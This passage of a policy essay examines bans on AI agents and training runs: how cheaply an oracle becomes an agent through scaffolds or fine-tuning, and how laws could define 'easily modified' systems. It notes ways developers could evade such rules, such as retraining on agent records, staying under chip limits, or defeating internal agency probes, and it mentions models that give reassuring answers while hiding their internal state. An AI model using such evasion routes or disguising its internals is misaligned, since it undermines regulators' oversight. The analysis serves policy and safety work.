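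Critics doubt the motives behind these plans and their effects. Karpf grants that Amodei may be sincere, but points out that his company is winning the race and questions whether the industry should police itself. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, worries that rules only large laboratories can afford to follow would protect them from competitors. He also objects that Amodei doesn't say how to control the officials who could switch the technology off. This objection applies more strongly to a training ban, which would give officials more power.

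### Whether rivals defeat the case for a ban

Supporters of a ban reply to the companies that slowing down isn't enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Casar's response to Amodei: "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control." On foreign rivals, supporters reply that the ban should cover them too, as Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would.

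The argument from rivals is strong against a ban by one country but much weaker against a joint one. Suppose, for illustration, that the race as a whole carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and that slower foreign development would still carry an 8% risk if American companies withdrew. A purely American ban would then remove two percentage points of risk and give up the American lead. An agreement that stopped everybody could remove up to ten points, and neither country would fall behind the other.

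The American lead affects how long the United States could wait for China. Amodei estimates, according to Freedom Bunker, that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, which is close to Scher and colleagues' figure of six months. At either figure, a year-long American pause might use up the entire lead. Supporters of a ban would add that a lead is worth little to a country that can't control the system it builds first. Opponents who think developers can build such systems safely, as Amodei does, have no reason to accept this.

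Neither the US nor China has agreed to limit training. Trump has rejected a slowdown, and the hotline with China is only for sharing information about incidents. But governments can change their positions after an election or an accident, so their present refusal is better evidence of what they will do over the next two years than over the next twenty.

### How cheaper training lowers a size limit

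A ban on large training runs also has to account for rivals who don't yet have the resources to break it. If the computation needed to reach a given capability keeps falling threefold each year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, a regulator has to lower the limit at the same rate to keep capability constant. Over five years, the threshold of $10^{25}$ operations in the Sanders and Casar bill would have to fall by a factor of $3^5 = 243$, to about $4 \times 10^{22}$.

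This would make a ban harder to enforce, because developers would need far fewer chips. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, one Nvidia H100 performs about $3.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations a day. To finish $10^{25}$ operations in 90 days, a developer would need about 3,200 of them, at a cost of roughly $100 million at 2025 prices. Five years later, about 13 chips, costing around $400,000, could produce an equally capable model in the same time. That is fewer than the 16 chips that Scher and colleagues would let anyone keep outside a monitored facility. The regulator would then have to watch a great many small organisations instead of large companies.

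The regulator also needs a margin between adjustments. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the limit changes once a year, a run at the limit on the last day can achieve what would have taken three times as many operations on the first. The limit must therefore start the year at no more than a third of the level considered dangerous. Osogami's version of a training threshold has a similar weakness. He describes a case where long experience with models trained on $10^{24}$ operations might justify allowing $10^{25}$, but at the same rate of improvement, better algorithms alone would have the effect of that tenfold increase in about two years.

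A ban on large runs might slow the improvement in algorithms, which depends partly on large experiments. Critics can fairly say that if it didn't, a size limit would become either very intrusive or ineffective within a decade. Supporters can answer that a temporary ban would still be useful. Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A limit that became unenforceable after five years would have provided more than twice that time.

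## How far an oracle is from an agent

People who would exempt oracles from a ban and people who would include them disagree partly about how much extra data, computing power and engineering it takes to turn an oracle into an agent. If it takes a lot, a regulator could leave oracles alone and watch for attempts to convert them. If it takes little, anyone with a capable oracle already has most of a capable agent.

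Bengio and colleagues describe agency as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and "affordances" (the ability to act in the world), each of which is a matter of degree. They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they fear. An oracle already has the intelligence. To turn it into an agent, somebody has to add a goal and a way to act, using a scaffold, a search through the oracle's predictions, or further training.

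### Asking what to do next

The easiest way to turn an oracle into an agent is to put it in a scaffold, a program that repeatedly asks it what a good engineer would type next, runs the answer and adds the result to a log. The question gives the system a goal, and running the answers lets it act. The log serves as a memory, so each answer can take account of the earlier ones.

Bengio and colleagues think someone could accidentally turn a Scientist AI into an agent. They think the same is true of a language model that has only been pretrained. If the input states a goal, the model's output is a sample of what a person with that goal would presumably have written.

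### Searching through predictions

Some oracles would give only probabilities and never advice. Software can then do the choosing. In the earlier example, the system gave a 70% probability to a full disk and 30% to an expired certificate. Suppose a program asks it how likely each of three actions is to restore the site:

- deleting the old logs: 65%
- renewing the certificate: 30%
- restarting the server and changing nothing else: 4%.

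The program picks the action with the highest probability. In symbols, if $D$ is everything known so far, it chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_a P(\text{success} \mid a, D).$$

The program deletes the logs. If the site still doesn't load, the program adds that fact to $D$ and queries the oracle again. The failure makes an expired certificate much more likely, so the probability that renewing it will fix the site rises to about 77% (assuming that renewal works 95% of the time when the certificate has expired and 2% of the time otherwise). The program then renews the certificate. This looks from outside like an agent that persists until the site works, but the oracle has only estimated probabilities.

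Planning ahead takes more queries. If a job has six steps with ten options at each, there are $10^6$ possible sequences. A program that checks every sequence with the oracle needs a million queries, which would take nearly twelve days at one per second. Each additional step multiplies the number by ten, so a twelve-step job would take more than 30,000 years.

Asking a language model for a whole plan avoids the work of comparing a million plans to find a good one. The model writes the first step, then a second step that fits the first, and so on. It gives most of the bad options little probability from the start because the text it learned from was largely written by people who had already discarded them.

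Even if the oracle were prevented from writing plans, the program wouldn't need the full number of queries. At each step, it could query the oracle for how likely an expert would be to choose each of the ten options, then pick the most likely one. This would take 60 queries for the whole job and should yield a plan about as good as an expert's. To do better, the program could query how likely the job is to succeed if it takes a given option and an expert takes over afterwards, then pick the option with the highest estimate. This also takes 60 queries, and if the answers are accurate, the resulting plan is on average at least as good as the expert's.

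But the answers have to be about what an action would cause. Engineers usually reinstall an operating system only when a server is in a terrible state, so few of those servers recover quickly. An oracle that only reported this pattern would underestimate how well reinstalling works. Scientist AI's theories are supposed to describe causes and effects, which would let it answer hypothetical questions correctly. Bengio and colleagues want this feature for safety, but it would also make their system a better component for a search.

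### Why a scaffold may not be enough

An oracle that is good enough to advise a person may still be too unreliable to run a long job. If each step succeeds with probability $p$ and every step has to succeed, a job of $n$ steps succeeds with probability

$$p^n.$$

A technician would probably call an oracle excellent if it gave one bad answer in a hundred, but an agent built from it would fail at most long jobs. If each step is 99% reliable, all 100 steps of a job succeed about 37% of the time, compared with about 90% if each step is 99.9% reliable.

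This calculation assumes that any mistake ruins the job. If the agent notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, 99% reliability works as well as 99.9% without repairs. An oracle can therefore have nearly as much knowledge as a useful agent but lack the habit of checking and correcting its work.

Further training can give the model that habit, either by imitation of recorded jobs or by reinforcement learning (RL). This training requires access to the model's weights. A company that sells answers through a chat window can withhold them, but anyone who downloads an openly available model or steals a closed one has them.

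### What scaffolds have added without training

The best-known early estimate is Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They collected published results on ways to improve a finished model, and converted each gain into a common unit. If a model trained with $C$ operations performs as well after the improvement as an unimproved model trained with $C'$ would, the "compute-equivalent gain" is

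$$\frac{C'}{C}.$$

Most of the techniques surveyed had a gain above 5 on at least one test, and some exceeded 20. Training a model to use a web browser produced a gain of more than 13 on a set of questions and took about 0.01% as much computation as the original training. An agent scaffold produced a gain of more than 10 on short programming problems. It needed no training, but each use took about 80 times as much computation.

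Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and didn't have high confidence in any single estimate. They also left out the cost of human labour. Most of the tests behind the estimates involved short problems, so the figures are weak evidence about jobs with a hundred steps. Davidson and colleagues did establish that people can later get much more out of a model than the size of its original training run would indicate.

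In October 2026, Qin, Huang and colleagues published a much more direct test in *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*. They ran six openly available models that had only been pretrained as agents, without changing their weights. One of the tests was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs that the agent has to find and fix.

Pretrained models tend to go wrong when software prompts them as if they were chatbots. Qin and colleagues instead presented each job as a log already under way, with entries for reasoning, commands and results, and let the model continue it. Another model, which was post-trained, wrote the first three steps. The scaffold gave one hint if the model tried to finish without editing anything, and another if it repeated itself. The scaffold stopped each job after 30 steps.

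Four of the six models solved between 7% and 22% of the tasks. Qin and colleagues compared the two best with their post-trained versions:

| Result on SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.5-35B, pretrained | Qwen3.5-35B, post-trained | MiMo-V2.5, pretrained | MiMo-V2.5, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved in one attempt | 34.2% | 49.4% | 37.7% | 74.0% |
| Validly edited again after a failed test | 31.8% | 63.8% | 28.3% | 57.3% |
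| Explicitly submitted a solution | 20.6% | 52.2% | 26.8% | 89.0% |
| Ended with no change to the code | 22.6% | 13.0% | 34.7% | 1.6% |

With only a scaffold, one pretrained model solved about half as many tasks as its post-trained version, and the other about two thirds as many. The pretrained models were much worse at recovering from failed tests and at finishing, which fits the argument about reliability. MiMo-V2.5 solved 59% of the tasks at least once in eight attempts, but only 16% in all eight.

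This unreliability matters more for some jobs than for others. If automatic tests can check whether a repair is correct, a user can run the model eight times and keep a version that passes. This doesn't work for a payment or an email that has already gone out.

The scaffold's design made a large difference. On a sample of 100 tasks, the pretrained Qwen model solved 4% when it had to write everything in JSON, a rigid data format, and 33% with the format that Qin and colleagues chose. *APTBench* (2025) said that models struggle with complex instructions and multi-turn tasks before post-training, but some of that difficulty apparently came from how people presented the tasks. Any measurement of how much work it takes to turn a pretrained model into an agent is therefore provisional, because someone may find a better scaffold.

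The comparison doesn't isolate what post-training adds. The pretrained and post-trained models ran under different scaffolds, which is why Qin and colleagues call the result descriptive. The borrowed opening steps also helped the pretrained models somewhat. The software faults came from public projects, so any of the models' pretraining data may have included the official repairs.

### How little further training can do

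*LIMI* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) trained GLM-4.5, an openly available model with 355 billion weights, on just 78 records of software development and research. The model's average score on the AgencyBench benchmark rose from 45.1% to 73.5%. Training the same model on 10,000 examples from another collection raised the score only to 47.8%.

The records averaged 42,400 tokens but totaled only about 3.3 million. By the $6ND$ rule, one training pass through them takes about $7 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. A single H100 would perform that many operations in about five hours at the rate assumed earlier, although a model of this size wouldn't fit on one chip.

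The 78 examples improved GLM-4.5, a model already built for agent work, so the experiment doesn't show that so few examples can turn an oracle into an agent. The examples were records of GPT-5, a stronger model, working with four doctoral students on each job until it succeeded. If no capable agents existed, a developer would have to record people instead or find another source. The test may also have been close to the training material, since the paper's sample job and one of the ten benchmark tasks are both to build a Gomoku game. On other tests, without access to tools, the average score rose only from 48.7% to 50.0%.

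Choosing the examples also took skill. Xiao and colleagues tried three other collections of examples, and two of them made GLM-4.5 worse on AgencyBench. The result supports the narrower claim that a model with most of the necessary abilities can become a much better agent with very little computing power, given good demonstrations.

Developers have also started to put such demonstrations into pretraining. Qin and colleagues' model solved 10% of SWE-bench tasks before they added any records resembling agents' work, and 27% by the end of the stage in which they added them. In that stage they also lengthened the text the model was trained to handle from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, so the records may not explain the whole gain. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) reports a similar benefit with three sets of post-training data, though the results varied a great deal between sets. A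 developer can therefore move a model towards agency while training it only to predict text.

### The price of reinforcement learning

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published unusually detailed costs. Its base model took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives the cost of the reinforcement learning that followed. The company used 512 chips for about 198 hours to train a first version and for about 80 more hours to train R1 itself, plus 5,000 chip-hours to produce examples for fine-tuning. The total was about 147,000 chip-hours, or $294,000, roughly 5% of the cost of the base model.

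R1 is a reasoning model, however, and the training mostly made it better at answering hard questions. It scored 80% on a competition for talented school mathematicians, compared with 39% for DeepSeek-V3. On SWE-bench Verified, the score rose only from 42% to 49%. DeepSeek attributed the smaller gain to having very little RL data for software engineering. Almost all of R1's roughly 800,000 fine-tuning examples were a single question and answer.

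The 5% figure therefore measures the computing power used to turn an oracle into a better oracle. RL on long jobs would probably take more resources per attempt, because the model has to wait while commands run and may get feedback only at the end. The figure still shows that a developer can change a model's abilities a lot with a small fraction of the original computing power.

Expertise may be a bigger obstacle than chips. *PostTrainBench* (2026) measured how well AI agents could post-train models that had only been pretrained. The best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%, while the companies' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. With a few solved examples in the input, the pretrained models reached 18.1% without any further training. The tests included mathematics, science questions and writing, so they measure skill at post-training in general. The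 results suggest that in March 2026 a person with a pretrained model and an AI assistant couldn't easily reproduce the work of a professional team, though newer agents may well do better.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds new abilities

RL could teach an agent to do new things, or make it more consistent at things it could already do sometimes. If RL mostly adds consistency, an oracle exempt from the ban would already have most of the dangerous ability. If RL creates the ability, forbidding RL on long tasks would do more to prevent it.

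Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tried to separate the two. They gave a small chatbot, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a search tool, then trained one copy by RL on 200 questions and another to imitate expert solutions to the same questions. Each version got 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five searches per attempt. The researchers treated a question as beyond a version's ability if all 64 attempts failed.

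The most interesting questions, such as the nationality of a particular film's director, needed one search to find out what to search for next. Out of 100 such questions, the original model solved 77, the imitation-trained copy 73 and the RL-trained copy 81. RL made no difference on mathematics problems without the search tool, where both versions solved 84.

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands what agents can do on tasks of this sort, but the numbers are too small to settle it. The RL-trained copy solved five questions that the original couldn't and failed one that the original could solve. If RL had no effect on which questions were solvable, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. The evidence for a difference between RL and imitation is stronger, because RL did better on nine of the ten questions on which they differed, which would happen by chance only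 about 2% of the time.

Their explanation of the gain also makes it less important for a ban. RL mostly made the model favour those of its existing strategies that more often led to a correct answer. The model got better at combining what it found, and improved much less in what it searched for. A survey, *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026), likewise says that the limits of the base model remain "largely unbreached", although it describes methods intended to get past them.

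Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already been post-trained, so the experiment doesn't compare a pure predictor with an agent. The model is also small, and 200 questions are far fewer than a leading company would use. On balance, the evidence suggests that most of an agent's ability is present before RL, but only for the short tasks that researchers have tested.

### What these results cannot show

All of these experiments used language models whose pretraining data included a huge amount of text about people pursuing goals, and for recent models it probably also included a lot about AI agents. None of these models was an oracle designed to be hard to convert into an agent. A model trained only on chemical measurements might predict reactions very well but have learned nothing about how to rent a server.

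A general oracle is a harder case because it has to represent how people pursue their aims in order to predict or explain what they do. In the online discussion of the paper by Bengio and colleagues, one commenter argued that any system trained to predict agents over long periods will learn how they could achieve their goals. A Scientist AI might keep that knowledge separate from its own behaviour, but a search program could still query it about the consequences of each action.

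In the short term, Bengio and colleagues would adapt an existing leading model to estimate risks, and that version would inherit whatever the model had already learned about acting. They hope to later train a version from scratch. It might be harder to convert into an agent by continuing text, as Qin and colleagues did, because it wouldn't imitate what people write. Nobody has built one yet, so it isn't known how hard it would be to convert.

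The experiments also provide little evidence about the systems that Cohen and colleagues want to ban, because repairing a software fault in 30 steps is very different from pursuing a goal over months. Converting an oracle into an agent could take much more work for longer jobs, where small differences in reliability matter more. It could also take less work as oracles improve, since a more accurate oracle needs less correction. The existing results do not show which effect is stronger.

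### Whether training or use makes an agent

Commenters in the same discussion disagreed about whether an oracle is still an oracle once somebody uses it. One claimed that a Scientist AI is an agent if you plan to run the experiments it suggests or act on its advice in any way. Another replied that whether a system is an agent depends on its training, not on what people do with its outputs. A third suggested that the model alone might not be an agent, while the model together with the way people use it is.

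The best argument against the claim that any use of an oracle makes it an agent is that the two differ in how their outputs are selected. An agent's outputs are selected to bring about some outcome, so they depend on how people will respond, while an oracle's are selected by a standard, such as truth, that doesn't depend on the response.

Suppose the technician has decided to do the opposite of whatever the system recommends. An agent whose goal is a working website will recommend the wrong repair if it has information about her decision. An oracle will give the same answer as before, and the site will stay down. The defender excluded predictions that make themselves true, like the earlier election forecast, because people's response to such a prediction affects which answer is correct.

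This argument still holds, but it assumes that the developer has succeeded in building an oracle, as the defender acknowledged, and it applies only to the oracle by itself. Suppose a scaffold keeps querying the oracle for a command that would get the site working. If somebody blocks the first command, the scaffold reports this, and the oracle truthfully names another that would work. The oracle has no stake in the result, but together the oracle and scaffold push towards a working site and get around obstacles. The defender conceded that a scaffold could in principle produce dangerous agency just as easily as RL on long tasks.

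Whether the whole system is an agent therefore depends on more than training. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, the same weights solved 4% or 33% of the tasks depending on the format. But training matters too, since post-training nearly doubled one model's success rate, though under a different scaffold. These results roughly support the third commenter's view, with the addition that training strongly affects how good an agent the combination will be.

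Training that avoids outcomes in the world probably produces less agency for a given amount of computing power, but a commenter in the thread objected that it may also produce less useful ability. A developer who wants a system that can cure cancer might therefore need an oracle much larger than an agent that could do the same. If more computing power itself makes agency more likely to appear, some of the safety benefit would be lost. This objection has no clear answer yet. The commenter suspected that the net effect might depend on which ability the developer needs, and wasn't sure whether anyone could work it out without experiments.

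### When people carry out the advice

A company could turn an oracle into an agent without writing any software, by telling its employees to do whatever the oracle recommends and report back. The conversion would take no computing power and leave no scaffold to find.

Having people carry out an oracle's commands would slow the process down, but not always by much. If a technician takes ten seconds to paste in each command, a job of 100 commands takes her about 17 minutes. Any search through possible plans happens before she starts, so it still runs at computer speed. The main protection is that she can refuse, but this works only if she understands the commands well enough to see what is wrong with them and her employer lets her stop.

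The defender of oracles thought that asking for a plan was much less worrying than putting the oracle in a loop. One reason to agree is that people can read a complete plan before they begin, and the plan can't change when they try to stop it. This advantage shrinks if they return every hour with the latest results and ask for a revised plan, because they are then doing by hand what the scaffold does in a loop.

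Another commenter gave an example in which one answer from an oracle could be enough to create an agent. Someone asks the oracle what code to put into a robot and installs the code it supplies. The oracle has taken no action, but the code may direct the robot towards a goal, observe what happens and adjust.

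## Writing a legal boundary that covers agent-enabling systems

A ban on agents has to specify what officials should check when a company says its model is only an oracle. It also has to address *agent-enabling systems*, which are not agents but can become agents with little further work. If the ban excludes them, a developer can stop one step short of an agent and sell the nearly finished system. But including them may extend the ban to every capable language model, since one pretrained model with only a scaffold solved about two thirds as many software tasks as its post-trained version.

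### Banning the outcome people fear

A legislature could avoid defining agents by banning any AI that might cause human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, Hernandez (2025), a lawyer, argues that nobody could establish a violation of such a ban until it was too late to enforce it. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most mental work as well as people.) She would instead ban the features that make extinction possible, such as the ability to replicate without help, acquire resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically. Developers would be strictly liable, meaning that they would break the law by crossing the threshold, whatever they had intended. Hernandez notes that European data protection law already lets regulators fine a company for poor security even when no breach has occurred.

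Her argument goes a little too far, because a law can forbid creating a risk. Police can charge a reckless driver who hasn't hit anyone. But courts know a lot about what makes driving dangerous, and nobody has comparable experience with models that might end humanity. The same problem affects the Sanders and Casar definition where it covers systems able to plan and carry out humanity's disempowerment. It would be too dangerous for a prosecutor to prove that ability by letting the system try.

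tsvibt (2024), in *What could a policy banning AGI look like?*, had raised the problem of defining "AGI" or "trying to write an AGI", and also asked whether fuzzy definitions really matter when legal systems use them all the time. The best support for vagueness comes from criminal law, where crimes often turn on intent. The same killing can be murder or manslaughter depending on what the killer meant to do, and juries decide this from messages, preparations and conduct. A statute could similarly make it a crime to try to build a forbidden agent. Prosecutors would have plenty of evidence at first, since AI companies openly advertise their plans for agents.

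Hernandez answers that society can survive a wrong verdict in a murder trial but might not survive one here. She also expects a ban to follow the EU AI Act, which punishes prohibited practices mainly with fines that a rich company can treat as a business expense. That objection is weaker against the Sanders and Casar bill, which includes long prison sentences. More seriously, the intent test misses developers who sincerely mean to build an oracle. Their customers may convert it into an agent, or it may behave like one without anyone having planned it.

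Hernandez cites nuclear treaties and figures such as 8 kilograms of plutonium as a model for precise limits. That figure is the "significant quantity" that international inspectors use to plan their checks, and a state may lawfully hold far more under inspection. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to acquire nuclear weapons but doesn't define them. Precise rules can also be easy to get around. When Congress banned "assault weapons" in 1994, it listed features such as bayonet mounts, and manufacturers removed those features and sold otherwise similar rifles. A workable law would probably use intent to punish deliberate evasion and measurable limits to cover everyone else.

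### Six things an official could check

*LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* (Weil, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) advised California on which models an AI law should cover. It recommends judging a definition by how closely it tracks the risk, how hard it is to evade, how easily a company can tell whether it applies, and how well it will keep up with the technology. At least six tests could be used to decide which models are covered, and each does badly on at least one of these criteria.

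Under a test of the *training objective*, an official reads the code and training records to find out what the developer rewarded. This test is closest to Cohen and colleagues' definition of a long-term planning agent. It wrongly covers programs that plan well within a board game, and it also misses goal-directed behaviour that a model learns from text. A developer could get around the test by recording an agent's successful jobs and training a new model to predict those records, then truthfully say that the new model was trained only to predict.

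To test *measured capability*, the official gives the finished system difficult tasks. The results track risk better than the size of a training run does, but a rule based on them would wrongly cover a highly skilled oracle that nobody will ever connect to anything. It would also miss abilities that the testers fail to bring out. For example, the pretrained Qwen model that solved 4% of software tasks in one format and 33% in another would pass or fail depending on the scaffold the testers used.

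The official measures the *size of the run* by counting operations. Weil and colleagues consider this measure clear and hard to evade, and recommend it as a first filter, complemented by capability tests. Used alone, it wrongly catches large models that do only harmless work and misses small, efficient agents.

A test of *agency measured inside the model* would examine the network's internal activity while it runs. It could wrongly catch a chatbot that firmly refuses to help with crimes, because that firmness may look like a rigid preference. It could also miss an agent whose persistence comes from its scaffold, the surrounding software, which keeps restarting a compliant model.

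The *conversion cost* test requires engineers to try to turn the system into an agent on a fixed budget. It wrongly catches models whose owners guard the weights well and would never convert them. It misses systems that defeat the engineers but would yield to a better method. If $c^*$ is the cost of the cheapest possible conversion and $\hat{c}$ is the cost of the cheapest one the engineers find, then

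$$\hat{c} \ge c^*.$$

An attempt that succeeds within the budget therefore proves that a system is easy to convert, but the system may still be easy to convert if the attempt fails.

Finally, an official can examine a system's *actual use* by checking what it is connected to and who approves its actions. This test wrongly covers a harmless assistant that books meeting rooms unattended. It misses stolen models, secret projects and systems whose every command is pasted in by a technician who doesn't read it. It also can't be applied until a system is in use, which is too late for a ban on training.

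The table applies an example of each test to five systems. It assumes that the chess engine learned by playing against itself in a small training run, and that the other four systems each took $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Nobody has built a Scientist AI, so its column is based on how Bengio and colleagues expect it to work.

| Test | Chess engine | Pure text predictor | Chat model trained on human ratings | Scientist AI | RL-trained coding agent |
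|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training objective: RL on tasks with many steps | covered | not covered | not covered if people rate single answers | not covered | covered |
| Measured capability: expert level in many fields | not covered | depends on the testers' scaffold | covered if good enough | covered if it works as hoped | covered if its skill extends beyond software |
| Size of the run: above $10^{24}$ FLOP | not covered | covered | covered | covered | covered |
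| Measured agency: internal score above a ceiling | method designed for language models | unknown, may vary with the text it continues | unknown | should be low, but unmeasured | probably high, but unmeasured |
| Conversion cost: becomes a useful software agent for under 1% of its training compute | not covered | probably covered | probably covered | unknown | already an agent |
| Actual use: acts without a person approving each step | covered if it plays unattended | covered only in a scaffold | covered only in a scaffold | covered only in a scaffold | covered in normal use |

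The training objective is a fairly good test for Cohen and colleagues' ban. It separates the coding agent from the three systems that mainly answer or predict, and the ban's capability limit would exempt the chess engine. For a ban that also covers agent-enabling systems, conversion cost is the most relevant test because it measures what lawmakers are worried about, which is how easily a system can be turned into an agent. This test is expensive to run, so a regulator might apply it only to systems above a certain size, which would spare the chess engine from testing.

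### Measuring agency inside a model

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose making agency itself the thing that regulators measure and limit. Joshua Joseph is chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, and Seán Boddy is a research coordinator there. They argue that most tests of AI agents mix up agency and intelligence, since an agent that finishes more tasks might be more persistent or just cleverer. They split agency into three parts:

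- preference rigidity, or how consistently a system keeps the same preferences and ways of deciding across tasks
- independent operation, or how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without asking a person
- goal persistence, or how far it keeps pursuing a goal by changing its approach when something blocks it.

Their method uses the numbers that a network computes at each layer as it processes text. A "reader probe" is a simple formula, trained on examples, that estimates from these numbers how much of one property is present. A "control probe" supplies a direction $v$ in which to push the numbers. If $h$ is the network's internal state at a chosen layer, the software replaces it with

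$$h + \alpha v,$$

and adjusts $\alpha$ until the reader probe's score reaches a target between −1 and 1. Boddy and Joseph call this an "agency slider". A system running critical infrastructure might get a low setting for independence and a high one for persistence, while a research assistant could have more independence. Regulators could require tests at standard settings, set different limits for different industries, and impose a ceiling on all systems. Insurers could charge more for systems with high scores.

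The proposal has little direct evidence behind it. Boddy and Joseph ran no experiment and say that their approach needs validation. They rely mainly on 2024 work in which Chen and colleagues used probes to detect and change a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and social status. A model's estimate of a user's age is much simpler than its tendency to persist for hours. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, lists control over the goals of language-model agents as a possible future application. It cites a precedent from 2023, in which Mini and colleagues changed the goal pursued by an RL-trained agent, a small network that solved mazes.

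More recent work has begun to study language-model agents directly. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes probes for an agent's beliefs about its surroundings and its plans for several steps ahead, and compares the results with the agent's behaviour. This method could help an inspector work out what an agent is trying to do, but it does not measure how much agency a model has, and a legal ceiling would need such a measure.

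Another difficulty is that units of $\alpha$ may not be comparable between models. Boddy and Joseph define one unit as a shift of one standard deviation in the reader probe's score on a set of calibration tasks, and expect this to give settings the same meaning in every model. But one unit is a much smaller change in a model whose persistence hardly varies between tasks than in one whose persistence varies a lot. A developer might also train a model, deliberately or not, in a way that lowers its score without changing its behaviour, and anyone who has the weights can delete the slider.

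Reading a model's internal states could still be useful, because a model can learn to give reassuring answers but its internal activity may be harder to disguise. At present, the method is better suited to choosing which models to examine more closely than to deciding which are legal.

### Guns that "may readily be converted"

The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders used the words "can easily be modified" in its summary of the bill, but *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports a definition from the bill's text that omits them. If Congress wanted to restore these words, it could look at how existing laws deal with objects that people can convert into something dangerous.

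Under the Gun Control Act of 1968, a firearm includes a weapon that "may readily be converted" to fire a projectile using an explosive. In 2022 the federal firearms agency (ATF) issued a rule that applied this definition to certain kits of gun parts, which buyers had been assembling into untraceable "ghost guns". The ATF listed eight factors for deciding whether a weapon can be readily converted: time, ease, expertise, equipment, availability of parts, expense, scope of the work and feasibility.

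The Supreme Court upheld the rule by seven votes to two in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025). Justice Neil Gorsuch's majority opinion discussed a kit called "Buy Build Shoot", which a first-time builder had turned into a working pistol in 21 minutes, using common tools and online videos. He argued that people often use the name of a finished object for an unfinished one, as when an author calls a draft her novel. The challengers had claimed the rule was invalid in every case, so one clear example was nearly enough to defeat them. The Court accepted that other kits might need too much work to count as weapons, but didn't say where the line falls.

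Earlier cases suggest that the line could be far from 21 minutes. In 1973 a federal appeals court held that a gun could be "readily restored" to automatic fire even though the job would take about eight hours in a properly equipped machine shop. A company would face similar uncertainty about the word "easily" in an AI law, and a wrong guess could lead to a prison sentence.

A statute could adapt the ATF's factors by specifying who converts the model into an agent, with what resources, and in how much time. For example, it might cover a model if three competent engineers could within a month turn it into an agent that reaches a set score, using public software and no more than 1% of the original computing power. An official could test this in much the same way the ATF tested the kit. Qin and colleagues' experiment with pretrained models is close to such a test.

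The comparison with gun kits has limits. A kit's one obvious purpose was central to the Court's view that it was already a weapon, so the same reasoning would not make a text predictor with thousands of uses an agent. The work needed to finish a kit also stays about the same over time, whereas a model can become easier to convert after its release because somebody publishes a better scaffold. The developer would then possess an illegal system without having changed it. A fair law would need a date for the test and a procedure for models that fail it later.

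Classifying a model as an agent would also have stricter consequences than classifying a kit as a firearm. When a kit counts as a firearm, dealers need licences, the kit needs a serial number and buyers need background checks, but adults can generally still buy one. A training ban would forbid anyone to make a model classified as an agent. Courts may read "readily" broadly when the result is a background check, but they would have reason to read "easily" more narrowly when the result is a total ban.

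### Chemicals that could become weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, covers substances that have both peaceful and military uses. Its definition of a chemical weapon includes toxic chemicals and their *precursors*, the ingredients for making them, unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Because the definition combines intent with physical evidence, inspectors can check a factory owner's claim that he is making pesticides by comparing his stock with what a pesticide factory needs.

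The Convention also sorts the chemicals that need the most monitoring into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemicals that have little or no peaceful use and are either weapons, such as sarin, or ingredients a single production stage away from one. A country may hold no more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in large amounts, including triethanolamine, an ingredient in cosmetics. Governments must declare factories that make more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year, and inspectors can visit those that make more than 200 tonnes.

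An AI law could use tiers in the same way. General text predictors have many uses, so developers might only have to report them and protect their weights. Stricter rules could apply to a model that needs only one more short training run to become a capable agent and has few other uses. This suggests that a test for whether a system can "easily be modified" should consider both how close it is to being an agent and its legitimate value, which gun law considers less clearly.

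The rule about types and quantities could be even more useful, because it lets officials check a developer's stated intentions. Suppose a company claims to be training an oracle for medical questions, but its computers hold 50,000 simulated web servers and a program that rewards a model for repairing them. An inspector could notice the mismatch before the company finished training a model.

The comparison with chemical precursors also fails on quantity. A kilogram of a precursor is used up in making a limited amount of poison, but one copy of a model can be used to make any number of AI agents, and a thief can copy it without anything going missing. Chemists also know which reactions produce a nerve agent, so experts can list the important precursors. AI researchers are still discovering how to turn predictors into agents, so a similar list for AI could be out of date within months.

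### The European rules on general-purpose models

The EU AI Act avoids having to separate agents from oracles by regulating *general-purpose AI models*, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The definition applies whether a model acts or only answers questions. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest, as a rough indication, that a model qualifies if its training took more than $10^{23}$ FLOP and it can generate language, images from text or video from text. The pure text predictor, the chat model and the coding agent in the table would all qualify, but the chess engine would not.

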